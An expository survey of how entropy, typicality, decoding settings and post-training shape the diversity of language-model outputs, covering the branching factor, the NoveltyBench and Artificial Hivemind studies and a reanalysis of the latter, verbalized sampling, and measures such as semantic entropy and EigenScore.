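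The average entropy per token can depend on which text the model produces. Suppose a model is equally likely to begin a formulaic reply, with 0.5 bits of entropy per token, or a free story, with 3 bits. After 100 tokens, the total surprisal will usually be near 50 bits for a reply and near 300 bits for a story. Each text is consistent with the theorem, but the overall average of about 175 bits is far from the typical value for either kind. The entropy of a prompt's whole output distribution is therefore a more reliable guide to a typical output when the outputs are all of one kind.

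Mudireddy and colleagues checked the theorem on texts sampled from GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B, with each step limited to the 100 most probable tokens. The average surprisal stayed within two standard deviations of the predicted value throughout, even for the longest texts, some of which were repetitive or ungrammatical. An article from *Harper's Magazine* had a far higher average surprisal under Llama than the theorem predicts for the model's own output. Excerpts from *Alice in Wonderland* and *The Great Gatsby*, which the model had memorised, had a lower average surprisal than predicted.

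### Ratings that rise and then fall

None of this explains why people should prefer typical text. The evidence that they do comes from ratings. In *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation* (Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues, 2021), crowdworkers rated continuations on a five-point scale from "Terrible" to "High Quality". Each context had 100 sentences of equal length, chosen to cover a wide range of probabilities under the model. The researchers averaged the ratings over groups of five sentences with similar probabilities.

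The average rating rose with probability up to a point and then fell. Zhang and colleagues call the decline at high probabilities the likelihood trap. In one example, GPT-2 continued an opening about the Atlanta Falcons' unbeaten start to a season. A continuation with a log-probability of −177 was nonsense, one at −74 was a reasonable sentence about the team's players, and one at −14 repeated the opening.

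Judging such text is difficult. In a related experiment, five people who rated the same samples agreed only slightly on which of two was better, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.196, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Average ratings can still reveal a trend, but they are weak evidence about any single sentence.

*On the probability–quality paradox in language generation* (Meister, Wiher and colleagues, 2022) proposes a reason for the turning point. People use language to convey information efficiently without being misunderstood. Text is hard to process if it carries too much information and dull if it carries too little. The paper's expected information hypothesis is that text seems human when its surprisal is close to the entropy of natural language.

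The test used a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on stories and a BART model fine-tuned on news summaries, each with seven kinds of decoding method. Five people rated each example. For every input, 100 plain samples provided estimates of the model's entropy and the standard deviation of the surprisals. The surprisal of human-written texts and the best-rated model outputs was within one standard deviation of the entropy more often than that of plain samples. Texts within that range also had higher average ratings than texts outside it.

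The worst-rated texts mostly had surprisal far below the entropy, as one would expect since several of the methods compared were greedy or beam searches. The experiment is therefore better evidence that overly predictable text is bad than that the best text has surprisal exactly equal to the entropy.

Post-training changes the relation again. If a model follows the ideal formula for preference tuning given earlier, the log-probability of an output under the new model equals its log-probability under the starting model, plus its reward divided by β, minus a constant. In a large collection of plain samples from the new model, the average log-probability under that model is close to minus its entropy, so the average log-probability under the starting model and the average reward divided by β must add up to nearly a constant. Tan, Valvoda and colleagues (2024), in *A Probability-Quality Trade-off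 in Aligned Language Models*, conclude that when one such collection has a higher average reward than another, it has a lower average log-probability under the starting model. They also found this trade-off in open post-trained models. The trade-off concerns averages over collections, and "quality" here means the score of a reward model, so it does not show which of two particular replies a person would prefer.

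### When typical samples read badly

In a separate comparison of decoding methods, with over 38,000 paired ratings, Zhang and colleagues found that plain sampling was the worst. Plain samples are typical of the model, so this result suggests that being typical is not enough to make text good. The model only approximates human writing, and its typical set need not coincide with the set of texts people would write. Ahmed and Singh stress that a small error at each token can become a large mismatch in entropy over a long text.

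One can measure the mismatch by comparing the model's average surprisal on its own samples with its average surprisal on human text. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) found that the entropy of each new word rose over the course of text generated by GPT-2 and an older kind of network. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) repeated the test on four families of base models with up to about 70 billion parameters. The models continued Wikipedia articles, stories and computer programs for up to 1,024 tokens, with no truncation and a temperature of 1. Entropy per token rose as the outputs grew longer, while surprisal on the human originals stayed level or fell slightly.

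Cao and colleagues suggest this happens because the model occasionally draws a rare token, which puts it in an unfamiliar context where its predictions are worse. Larger models were only slightly better on ordinary text. At a rate of improvement close to the one they observed, they calculate that cutting the error tenfold would take ten billion times as much data. The error shrank faster with model size on computer code. Lowering the temperature or tuning on instructions reduced entropy, but it also made the model assign lower probability to human text, which they count as a loss of diversity.

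### Choosing tokens near the expected surprisal

Locally typical sampling (Meister, Pimentel and colleagues) is meant to correct the mismatch one token at a time. At each step it computes the entropy of the next-token distribution and ranks the tokens by how far their surprisal is from that entropy, closest first. It keeps tokens from the top of this list until their total probability reaches a threshold τ, rescales their probabilities to sum to 1, and draws one.

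Suppose one token has a probability of 0.3 and fourteen others have 0.05 each. The entropy is 3.55 bits. The leading token has a surprisal of 1.74 bits and the others 4.32, so the others are closer to the entropy. With τ at 0.7, locally typical sampling keeps those fourteen and drops the most probable token. Top-p truncation at 0.7 would keep the leading token and eight of the others. But if one token has nearly all the probability, its surprisal and the entropy are both close to zero, so locally typical sampling keeps it.

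The justification is that speakers seem to avoid words that carry far too much or too little information. A very predictable second half of a sentence doesn't make up for a nonsensical first half, even if the total surprisal is typical. Meister, Pimentel and colleagues also used models trained for three tasks to measure the surprisal of each word in human-written text, and found that it tended to be near the model's entropy at that point. In story writing and summarisation, their method produced text that matched the quality of text from top-p sampling and a similar method, and was less repetitive.

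Despite its name, the method does not sample from the typical set. Applied to the biased coin with τ at 0.7 or below, it keeps only heads, because the surprisal of heads (0.51 bits) is closer to the entropy (0.88 bits) than the surprisal of tails (1.74 bits) is. It would then return the mode every time. The equipartition theorem does not settle whether the method is useful for text, which is an empirical question. Aboulalaâ reports that the method is less widely used than top-p truncation.

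### The branching factor

Entropy grows with length, so comparing the spread of short and long outputs requires a rate. In *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025), this is the branching factor, the effective number of next tokens at an average step:

$$B = 2^{H/N}$$

Here *H* is the entropy of the output distribution in bits and *N* is the length of the outputs in tokens. A tree with *B* equally probable branches at every step would have the same entropy after *N* steps. The biased coin has a branching factor of 1.84, compared with 2 for a fair coin.

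Yang and colleagues estimated the branching factor from 50 samples per prompt. For long outputs, they divided each sample's surprisal by its length, averaged the results, and exponentiated the average. An average of half a bit per token, for example, gives a branching factor of 2^0.5, or about 1.41. The theorem of Mudireddy and colleagues justifies using the surprisal of the sampled tokens in place of the full entropies. For short outputs, where this substitution is less reliable, Yang and colleagues computed the entropy of the next-token distribution at every step. They sampled at a temperature of 1 with top-p truncation at 0.9, so the figures describe slightly narrowed distributions.

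Base models from the Llama 2 and Llama 3 families typically had branching factors two to five times those of their post-trained versions. The difference was greatest at the start of the output, where it could be tenfold, for example 12 for the base model and 1.2 for the post-trained one. Post-training affected the branching factor much more than model size, model generation or the amount of information in the prompt did.

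Checkpoints from one publicly released training pipeline show that most of the narrowing on story writing happened during supervised fine-tuning. The branching factor fell from 4.05 to 2.35 after that stage, and to 2.17 after either of two common forms of preference tuning. Supervised fine-tuning also had the larger effect in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, with a drop of 42.3% compared with 20.5% for preference tuning. In the 13-billion-parameter version, preference tuning had the larger effect, so the stage that matters most varies between models.

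Yang and colleagues suspect that post-training mainly steers the model into narrow branches already in the base model. When the base model Llama-3-70B was unsure of its next token, they let a smaller post-trained model supply a single word. These interventions came mostly near the start, and the base model's branching factor then fell quickly. This fits the earlier example of the nurse stories, where a forced opening led to a very different part of the same tree. These results do not rule out other effects of post-training.

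The branching factor also tended to fall as an output went on, in both base and post-trained models, even when the prompt consisted of random characters. Replacing the beginning of the text with random tokens made the branching factor jump, after which it started falling again. This suggests that the model's own preceding text causes much of the decline.

This appears to contradict the rising entropy that Cao and colleagues measured. Truncation is the most likely explanation. Top-p sampling at 0.9 removes the rare tokens that, according to Cao and colleagues, disrupt the model's later predictions. The plausible tokens that remain each make the next ones easier to predict.

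A low branching factor should make the choice of settings less important, since there are fewer alternatives to remove. Yang and colleagues tested this on multiple-choice questions in science and mathematics:

| Model | Accuracy at temperature 0.6, top-p 0.9 | Accuracy with plain sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B (base) | 78.0% | 63.5% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 78.5% | 75.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 54.0% | 37.0% |
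| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 63.0% | 50.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 66.3% | 59.7% |

The base models lost more accuracy than the post-trained models of the same size, as expected. But the small Instruct model still lost a fifth of its accuracy, so the settings still matter after post-training.

At the lower temperature, the two 70-billion-parameter Llama models had branching factors of 1.31 and 1.28 on these questions. This difference compounds with each token, so over 100 tokens a branching factor of 1.31 gives about ten times as many effective texts as one of 1.28.

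### What typicality leaves out

If we relabelled the invented puzzle so that 15 was right and 12 was wrong, the model's accuracy would change from 40% to 45%, but every surprisal and the entropy would stay the same. Both kinds of solution are typical because both are common. The definition of typicality doesn't depend on whether an output is true, so a typical output can be false, and a model trained on a popular misconception may repeat it in nearly every sample.

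The effective number of strings does not measure variety of meaning either. The 97 effective strings of the invented distribution include many wordings of the same two answers. A model that phrases one idea in thousands of ways can have a higher entropy than a model that gives several quite different answers.

The contrast between the mode and typical outputs also disappears when the distribution is concentrated enough. Suppose a model gives one reply a probability of 0.99 and divides the rest equally among 100 others. The entropy is 0.15 bits, the effective number of replies is 1.1, and the mode's surprisal is 0.01 bits, so the mode is also the typical output. Grammar correction is an intermediate case, in which the mode averages about 40% of the probability.

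The longer the output, the more concentrated the model's distribution must be at each token for the most probable output to appear in a few samples. With a branching factor of 1.2 throughout, a 10-token reply has about six effective versions, and the most probable one may well appear in a handful of samples. A 100-token reply has about 83 million effective versions.

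## Diversity as the number of different meanings

The invented distribution has 97 effective strings but far fewer different answers. If we count outputs as the same when they end in the same answer, and treat the hundred assorted strings as one class, there are five equivalence classes, with probabilities of 0.05, 0.40, 0.45, 0.099 and 0.001. Their entropy is 1.60 bits, equivalent to about 3 equally probable classes.

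An exact relation connects the two counts:

$$H(\text{strings}) = H(\text{classes}) + \sum_{C} p(C)\,H(\text{strings within } C)$$

The strings have an entropy of 6.60 bits, so about 5 bits, or three quarters of the total, come from differences between strings in the same class. The branching factor also includes these differences, because its formula uses the entropy of strings.

Grouping also changes what is most probable. The most probable string is "I don't know", but the most probable class is the wrong solutions ending in 15, with 45% of the probability.

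### Comparing words and vectors

The cheapest measures of variety look only at wording. An n-gram is a run of *n* consecutive words or tokens, and a common score is

$$\text{distinct-}n = \frac{\text{number of different } n\text{-grams in the outputs}}{\text{total number of } n\text{-grams in the outputs}}$$

A score for distinct 4-grams penalizes repeated phrases, but outputs that express one idea in different words each time still score high. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for higher scores from a reward model, a network that rates quality. The average number of different meanings per prompt, as counted by a benchmark described below, fell from 5.28 to 2.08, while the score for distinct 4-grams fell only from 93.9% to 92.8%. For a Llama model with 70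 billion parameters, the number of meanings fell from 2.95 to 2.31 while the 4-gram score rose from 91.7% to 94.6%.

Embeddings are meant to look past the wording. An embedding model turns each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that similar texts get vectors pointing in similar directions. The cosine similarity of two vectors *u* and *v* is

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

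The cosine similarity of two text embeddings equals 1 when they point in the same direction and is close to 0 for unrelated texts. Averaging it over all pairs of outputs measures how alike the outputs are. Paraphrases can score high even if they share few words, but the score also reflects topic, length and style, and someone has to choose the value above which two texts count as having the same meaning.

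### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy applies the calculation from the start of this section to real models. The analyst draws a number of outputs and checks each pair for mutual entailment. One text entails another if anyone who accepts the first must also accept the second. As answers to a question about Scotland's capital, "Edinburgh" and "The capital is Edinburgh" entail each other, so they belong in the same class. A second language model usually makes these judgements. The analyst then adds up the probabilities within each class and takes the entropy of the totals:

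$$p(C \mid x) = \sum_{y \in C} p(y \mid x), \qquad H_{\text{sem}} = -\sum_{C} p(C \mid x)\,\log_2 p(C \mid x)$$

If the model's probabilities are hidden, the share of samples in each class can be used to estimate *p*(*C*). Ten samples then give an entropy of at most log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits, so a small sample understates the variety of a distribution with many meanings.

Mutual entailment works well for short factual answers. Two jokes about coffee, or two stories with the same plot but different names, rarely entail each other, so nearly every output for a creative request would form its own class.

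### NoveltyBench and the patient user

In *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) propose a different rule for open-ended requests: two outputs are different only if a user who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. They labelled 1,100 pairs by this rule and fine-tuned a small network on 1,000 of them. The paper's main text reports that the network agreed with the human labels on 79% of the remaining 100 pairs, but its appendix reports 71%.

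Their program sorts outputs into classes by comparing each new output with a random member of every existing class. It puts the output in the first class that matches, or starts a new class if none does. The result can depend on the order of the outputs, because the network may classify A as the same as B and B as the same as C, but A as different from C. Distinct*ₖ* is the number of classes among *k* outputs. With the five classes of the invented distribution, ten samples would contain 3.05 classes on average. The false statement about a calculator would appear in about 1 in 100 sets of ten samples.

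A count of classes rewards nonsense as long as it is varied. The benchmark therefore has another score, based on an imagined user who looks at one output after another. After each one, the user asks for another with probability *p* and otherwise stops:

$$\text{utility}_k = \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\, n_i\, u_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{p^{\,i-1}}{1+p+\dots+p^{\,k-1}}$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight of output *i*, which is multiplied by *p* at each step. The output's quality, $u_i$, comes from a reward model, on a scale from 1 to 10, and $n_i$ is 1 if the output starts a new class and 0 if it repeats an old one. Zhang, Diddee and colleagues set *p* at 0.8 and *k* at 10, so the first output carries 22% of the weight and the tenth 3%. A model that gives the same perfect answer ten times scores 2.24, while one that gives ten different answers, each rated 5, scores 5.

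The benchmark has 1,100 prompts. Zhang, Diddee and colleagues wrote 100 of them, which ask for random choices, facts with many possible answers, creative writing or opinions. The other 1,000 are real requests to ChatGPT that seemed to allow varied answers. Each of 20 models answered every prompt ten times at a temperature of 1. These are some of the results:

| Model | Classes in 10 samples | Utility (maximum 10) |
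|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 2.04 | 2.67 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 3.03 | 3.77 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.20 | 3.39 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.74 | 2.81 |

Smaller models in a family usually produced more classes than larger ones. More variety did not always make a model more useful. Llama 3.2 1B produced the most classes of any model but had a lower utility than Llama 3.1 405B.

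Eight of the researchers also answered the 100 prompts they had written. Asked for the best car to get in 2023, they named eight different cars, while GPT-4o recommended the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid in all five answers the paper prints. This compares a group of people who each answered once with a single model that answered repeatedly. Zhang, Diddee and colleagues acknowledge that one person would probably repeat their recommendation, and that for some prompts users may prefer a consistent answer.

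### The Artificial Hivemind

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) found in *Artificial Hivemind* that different models tend to favour the same answers, so using several models may not give people much more variety. They collected 26,070 open-ended requests from real conversations with chatbots and used 100 of them to test more than 70 models, of which the main text covers 25. Each model answered each request 50 times at a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.9. They used an OpenAI embedding model to measure how similar the answers were.

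In 79% of model and request combinations, the model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers paired at random from the whole collection had similarities between 0.1 and 0.2. Answers from different models were also alike, with average similarities from 0.71 to 0.82 depending on the pair of models. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both began a description of phone cases with "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two Qwen models wrote an identical motto for a self-help page.

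Jiang and colleagues also pooled the 1,250 answers to each request and took the 50 that were most alike. On average, these 50 came from about eight models. If the models had nothing in common, all 50 would have come from one model.

The paper's best-known example is a request for a metaphor about time. When Jiang and colleagues reduced the embeddings to two dimensions and plotted them, they saw a large cluster around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

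### The reanalysis

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) retested this evidence. They used answers that Jiang and colleagues had shared from 43 of the original models, and collected new answers from 15 more recent models.

They dispute that the answers form two clusters. In their data, a two-dimensional plot captures only 25% to 41% of the variation in the embeddings, so it can make the answers look simpler than they are. They had a language model, Claude Fable 5, read each answer and record what it compared time to. Among the 750 new answers, 80.5% compared time to a river, 18.4% to a sculptor, 16.4% to a pickpocket and 13.6% to a weaver. Some answers offered several metaphors, so the shares add up to more than 100%. Among the original answers, 90.2% used a river, 4.5% a thief and 3.3% weaving.

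This corrects the description but does not make the models look much more varied. Schaeffer and colleagues convert the entropy of the comparisons into an effective number, as we did for the invented distribution. The effective number is 6.2 for all the new answers but only 1.9 for those that used only one metaphor. Schaeffer and colleagues agree that one idea dominates. They also found that time was among the least varied of the twelve topics they tested, which included love and travel, so the example is not representative.

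Their more important objection is to the baseline, which is the similarity between answers to unrelated requests. Such answers share no topic, vocabulary or format, so almost any two sensible answers to the same request will be more similar. Schaeffer and colleagues instead measured the similarity of answers that respond to the same request with different ideas, such as a river metaphor and a thief metaphor. The median similarity was 0.70 when a language model sorted the ideas and 0.72 when a clustering program did. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs had a similarity above 0.8, the value that Jiang and colleagues had treated as a sign of convergence.

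In one of Jiang and colleagues' tests, which used a sampling method meant to increase variety, 61.2% of pairs were still above 0.8, about two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas. The models do converge by this measure, but much less than the original baseline suggested. The figure of eight models among the 50 most similar answers is also hard to interpret. A random draw of 50 answers from the whole pool would have come from about 22 models, so eight lies well between the two extremes.

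The remaining dispute is about how to reduce repetition. Jiang and colleagues found that min-p sampling left most of the repetition in place, and concluded that the remedy had to come from training. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that a result for one sampling method is not evidence about other remedies that need no training, and that nobody had shown that min-p increases variety. They tried five rewordings of the metaphor request, such as asking the model to write as a poet known for startling imagery. Each rewording raised most of the embedding measures.

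The evidence that the rewordings produced new ideas is weaker. The effective number of ideas rose from 3.3 to 4.0 under the two best rewordings, which could easily be chance. The most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35%, but the proportion of answers that could not be classified rose from 20% to around 40%. Schaeffer and colleagues did not check whether the quality of the answers fell.

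Another version of Jiang and colleagues' paper is more cautious on all three points than the passages Schaeffer and colleagues quote. It describes the clusters as visually prominent regions of a two-dimensional plot, the random pairs as only a reference for the scale, and training as one part of a broader solution.

Schaeffer and colleagues do not claim to have settled whether the effect is real. Neither team knows how varied human answers to the same requests would be. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some online but suspected that language models had written most of them. The river is a very old metaphor for time, and people might favour it as strongly as the models do.

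### Counting exact words

Asking for a single word can avoid the problems of embeddings. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) gave 105 models 96 prompts such as "Name a tree", eight times each, and compared the answers by exact match. In 28 of the 96 categories, one word made up at least 80% of the answers. "Oak" made up 95% of the trees and "hammer" 95% of the tools. When asked simply to pick a word, the models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time.

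For 20 categories, Parikh compared the models with people, using psychologists' records of what participants named first. The most common answer's share averaged 69% among the models and 36% among the people, and the models' answers were more concentrated in 18 of the 20 categories. The comparison is imperfect because the participants were American undergraduates from about 2004 who were listing as many examples as they could. People also answer differently from models for personal reasons. For example, 66% of participants named the United States when asked for a country, which the models hardly ever did.

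Parikh also counted only each model's most frequent answer, so that each model, like each person, contributed one answer. In the 14 categories with full human data, the effective number of answers was 2.2 for models and 8.9 for people. This is better evidence that models converge more than people do than the embedding studies provide, but it covers only one-word answers, so the same may not be true of stories or advice.

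### Why preference training might narrow outputs

Zhang, Yu and colleagues propose a cause in *Verbalized Sampling* (2026). People tend to like text that is familiar and easy to read. If the people who compare replies for preference tuning share this habit, they will favour conventional replies even when others are just as good. The paper calls this typicality bias, and uses the log-probability under the starting model as a measure of how conventional a reply is:

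$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log p_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)$$

Here α is the strength of the bias. Putting this reward into the ideal formula for preference tuning from the first section gives

$$p_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) \propto p_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{\,r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\beta}$$

The last factor is the same for all equally good replies, so training raises their starting probabilities to a power above 1. If α equals β, the power is 2, and a joke that was three times as probable as another becomes nine times as probable. At a power of 10, it becomes about 59,000 times as probable. Even a perfect reward model and perfect training would not prevent this, because the bias is in the preferences themselves.

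To test for the bias, the researchers took 6,874 pairs of replies from a public collection, choosing pairs that raters had scored equally for correctness. Replies with a higher log-probability under a base model tended to get higher scores for helpfulness. The estimates of α were 0.57 and 0.65, depending on the base model, with an uncertainty of 0.07. The pairs were matched only on correctness, so the more conventional replies may have scored higher because they were clearer. The estimates also use the log-probability per token, while the formula uses that of the whole text, so we cannot infer from them how large the power is in practice.

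Typicality bias may well contribute to the narrowing, but timing is another reason it cannot be the full explanation. Much of the narrowing happens during supervised fine-tuning, before the model has learned from any comparisons between replies. Parikh ran the one-word prompts on the released stages of OLMo 3.1 32B. The share of answers that matched the most common answer among the 105 models was 23% for the base model, 54% after supervised fine-tuning, 58% after preference tuning and 57% after reinforcement learning. Yang and colleagues saw a similar drop in the branching factor during supervised fine-tuning, though not in every model.

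### Asking for several answers at once

*Verbalized Sampling* increases diversity by changing the prompt. For example, instead of asking for one joke about coffee, the user asks for five, with their probabilities. When asked for one joke, a model with a narrow distribution will repeatedly produce the most probable one. When asked for five, its most probable reply is a list, which normally contains five different jokes.

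In creative writing, this made outputs 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as a direct request did, and human ratings improved by 25.7%. It recovered 66.8% of the base model's diversity. More capable models gained more, and the researchers found no loss of factual accuracy or safety.

The stated probabilities may not be what makes verbalized sampling helpful. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compares it with a plain request for all the answers in one list. On a set of simple questions with up to 100 answers requested, GPT-4o scored 92.8% for coverage with the plain request and 77.6% with the original verbalized-sampling prompt. A Llama model with eight billion parameters scored 92.4% and 89.3%.

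With all these prompts, the model's earlier answers are part of the text it continues, so it can avoid repeating them. Zhang, Diddee and colleagues got a similar result by asking for a different answer after each reply. With this method, Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro roughly matched the variety of the eight human writers. Paraphrasing the prompt or telling the model to give unique answers helped only a little when its earlier answers were not in the text.

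### Whether the variety was lost

Every token keeps some probability, so training cannot remove a text from the distribution, but it can make the text so improbable that nobody will ever see it. If a different prompt easily brings the text back, the model can still produce it, and only its probability under the original prompt has fallen.

The success of list prompts suggests that this is true of much of the missing variety. Tests on base models also support this. For each category, Parikh took about six of the most common answers and measured the probability that base models gave each one. The base models already ranked the most common answer first in 56% to 68% of the categories, compared with the 17% expected by chance. Supervised fine-tuning of OLMo 3.1 32B did not increase the number of such categories, but it raised the favourite's average share of probability from 44% to 58%. *Is Convergence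 Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) similarly found in controlled experiments that the fine-tuning data could reveal and strengthen a model's convergence on an answer, but could not introduce it.

Fortier and colleagues also found that prompting alone can make a base model converge much as a post-trained one does. Some of a base model's apparent variety may therefore come from uncertainty about what kind of text it is continuing, which a prompt can remove by making clear that an answer should follow. If so, a method that restored all of the base model's diversity could still fall short of human diversity.

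Post-training can also turn an unlikely word into the most common answer. Parikh asked the base version of OLMo 3.1 32B 199 times to pick a word, and it never produced "serendipity". After supervised fine-tuning, "serendipity" was the most common answer, at 14%. Later stages reduced it to 2%. The base model's result is consistent with a probability of a fraction of a percent, but something in the fine-tuning raised it a great deal.

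A new prompt does not always spread the probability widely. When Parikh asked 44 models for an unusual fruit, they named 12 different fruits, compared with 4 for the ordinary request. But 44% of the answers were durian, and the three most common fruits made up 84%.

The greater variety of a list makes little difference to someone who asks for one joke. The direct request and the list request have separate output distributions, so a measurement of one does not describe the other. To change what people get from a direct request, developers have to change the model or rewrite the prompt before it reaches the model.

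Li and colleagues show that training can increase the number of different meanings in a model's answers. In their version of reinforcement learning, the model answers each prompt several times, and the program multiplies each answer's quality score by the share of the other answers that differ from it in meaning. An answer therefore gets a low reward if it repeats the others or is bad. With this reward, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model averaged 5.49 different meanings per prompt, compared with 2.08 when it was trained for quality alone. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the figures were 4.26 and 2.31. Both models also did better on tests of quality.

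This is the kind of evidence for a training remedy that Schaeffer and colleagues found missing from the Hivemind paper. But the network used to judge differences in meaning during training was trained on the same human labels as the one NoveltyBench uses for testing. Some of the gain may therefore come from the model learning what this kind of network classifies as different.

### Who decides which differences count

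Even the invented distribution has no single number of meanings. The result depends on how we group the strings:

| Grouping | Entropy (bits) | Effective number of classes |
|---|---|---|
| Every string separate | 6.60 | 97 |
| By final answer, each assorted string separate | 2.26 | 4.8 |
| By final answer, assorted strings together | 1.60 | 3.0 |
| Correct or not correct | 0.97 | 2.0 |

All of these counts are valid. A teacher who collects different ways of solving the puzzle might split the 40 correct solutions by method and get another count.

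Rios-Sialer argues that the people affected by a model should choose the distinctions. In his framework, they name the features they care about and score every text from 0 to 1 on each. A text then has a list of scores, Λ(*y*), and the average list over the model's outputs, ⟨Λ⟩, describes what the model does by default. The distance of a text from this default is its deviance:

$$\partial(y) = \frac{\lVert \Lambda(y) - \langle\Lambda\rangle \rVert}{\sqrt{n}}$$

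where *n* is the number of features. In his experiment with love stories about a nurse, the four features were a male nurse, a female nurse, a different-sex couple and a same-sex couple. The averages for the bare prompt were 0.017, 0.726, 0.990 and 0.000. A story about a woman who loves a man has a deviance of 0.14 from this default, and a story about two men has a deviance of 0.93.

The average deviance of the stories was 0.319 for the bare prompt. Forcing the opening "At the altar, the nurse and her partner" lowered it to 0.035, because nearly every story was then about a woman and a man. Changing "her partner" to "his partner" raised it to 0.622. In some of those stories, the nurse later became a woman and a male character was introduced to marry her.

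These numbers would be different if he had scored the stories for plot or setting. What he found might not even show up under NoveltyBench's rule, which treats two stories with the same plot and different character names as the same, so a switch from Sarah to Marcus would not necessarily create a new class. A reader who wants fresh plots might accept that rule, but it would not work for someone who wants to know whether male nurses ever appear. Rios-Sialer also points out that less variety can be desirable, as when a developer trains a model to stop producing toxic text.

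Choosing the distinctions does not settle how to detect them. Byun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Pairwise Equivalence Judgments*, tested three methods on scientific hypotheses written by language models. Each hypothesis explained an unexpected laboratory finding as a chain of biological steps. The researchers edited the hypotheses in known ways and checked whether each method judged the edited version to be a different explanation:

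| Edit | Word overlap | Embeddings | Language model as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the wording changed | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| First step of the chain replaced | 0% | 8% | 83% |
| A middle step replaced | 0% | 0% | 13% |

Changing the first step of a hypothesis changes the cause it proposes but leaves most of the text the same, so measures based on word overlap or embeddings hardly change. A set of hypotheses with many different causes could therefore look uniform by either measure.

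The judge's results depended heavily on its instructions. With no definition of "the same mechanism", it classified 38% of the pairs with a new first step as different. This rose to 83% with the full definition, and to 96% when the judge also had to assess each part of the chain separately. Changing the judge had much less effect. On 180 pairs of unedited hypotheses, three language models that used the full definition agreed with one another at least 96% of the time. Their agreement does not prove the definition right, because Byun and colleagues had decided in advance that a new first step makes a new mechanism and that a new middle step need not. A biologist interested in the middle of the chain might count a new middle step as a new mechanism.

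## Whether the spread of outputs fits the question

To judge whether a model's outputs have too many meanings or too few, we need a reference from outside the model as well as a count of the meanings. A request for a poem has many good responses, so a model that keeps returning nearly the same poem is too narrow. A model is too broad if it answers "What is the fastest land animal?" with cheetah, lion and ostrich in turn, since only one answer is correct. The invented distribution has about three effective answers, which is too many for a puzzle with one solution but would be far too few if the prompt had asked for a random number from 1 to 100.

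### Generation space size

Yu, Jabbar and colleagues (2025), in *Generation Space Size*, treat repetition and factual error as two forms of one mismatch. For a prompt *p*, let $G_t(p)$ be the space of correct outputs, counted by meaning, and let $G_m(p)$ be the space of outputs that model *m* could produce. The mismatch is the difference between their sizes:

$$\varepsilon_m(p) = |G_m(p)| - |G_t(p)|$$

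A negative value means that the model repeats itself, and a positive one that it produces outputs beyond the correct ones.

"Write an email to Dan" must allow fewer good responses than "Write an email", even though nobody knows how many either allows. Yu and colleagues used relations like this to build GSSBench, a collection of 9,300 pairs of prompts in which one prompt is known to allow more good responses than the other. In some pairs, one prompt adds requirements to the other, or joins several requests with "or". Other pairs match a request for a poem about the moon with a request for anything that is not a poem about the moon, or "What is the fastest land animal?" with "Name a land animal". In others, one prompt asks the model to choose from a short list and the other from a long one.

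A measure scores 1 on a pair of prompts if it gives the higher value to the prompt with the larger space, and 0 otherwise. Its pairwise accuracy is its average score over all pairs, and random guessing would average about 0.5. Since only the order counts, a measure could score perfectly without indicating how large any space is.

The best results came from versions of EigenScore, a measure that Chen and colleagues introduced in 2024 for detecting hallucinations. The program samples *K* outputs for a prompt (ten in this case), turns each into a vector, subtracts the average vector from all of them, and stacks the results as the rows of a matrix *Z*. The score is

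$$E = \frac{1}{K}\log\det\!\left(ZZ^{\top} + \alpha I\right) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log(\lambda_i + \alpha)$$

Each eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ of $ZZ^\top$ measures how far the outputs spread in one direction, and α is a small constant that keeps the logarithm finite. Suppose α is 0.001 and every output's vector has length 1. Ten identical outputs have no spread and score −6.91. If five outputs share one vector and the other five share another at right angles to it, the outputs spread in only one direction and score −6.06. Ten outputs whose vectors are all at right angles to one another score −0.69.

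| Measure | Llama-8B-Instruct | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| EigenScore, model's own vectors averaged over tokens and layers | 0.724 | 0.648 | 0.613 |
| EigenScore, vectors from a separate embedding model | 0.717 | 0.747 | 0.586 |
| Lexical similarity | 0.665 | 0.615 | 0.518 |
| Perplexity | 0.600 | 0.518 | 0.477 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.546 | 0.578 | 0.480 |
| EigenScore, original version | 0.535 | 0.572 | 0.510 |

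Semantic entropy did little better than guessing, probably because creative outputs rarely entail one another. The original EigenScore, which takes its vector from a single token, did no better. How well such a score works therefore depends heavily on how the program turns a text into a vector.

### What the benchmark assumes

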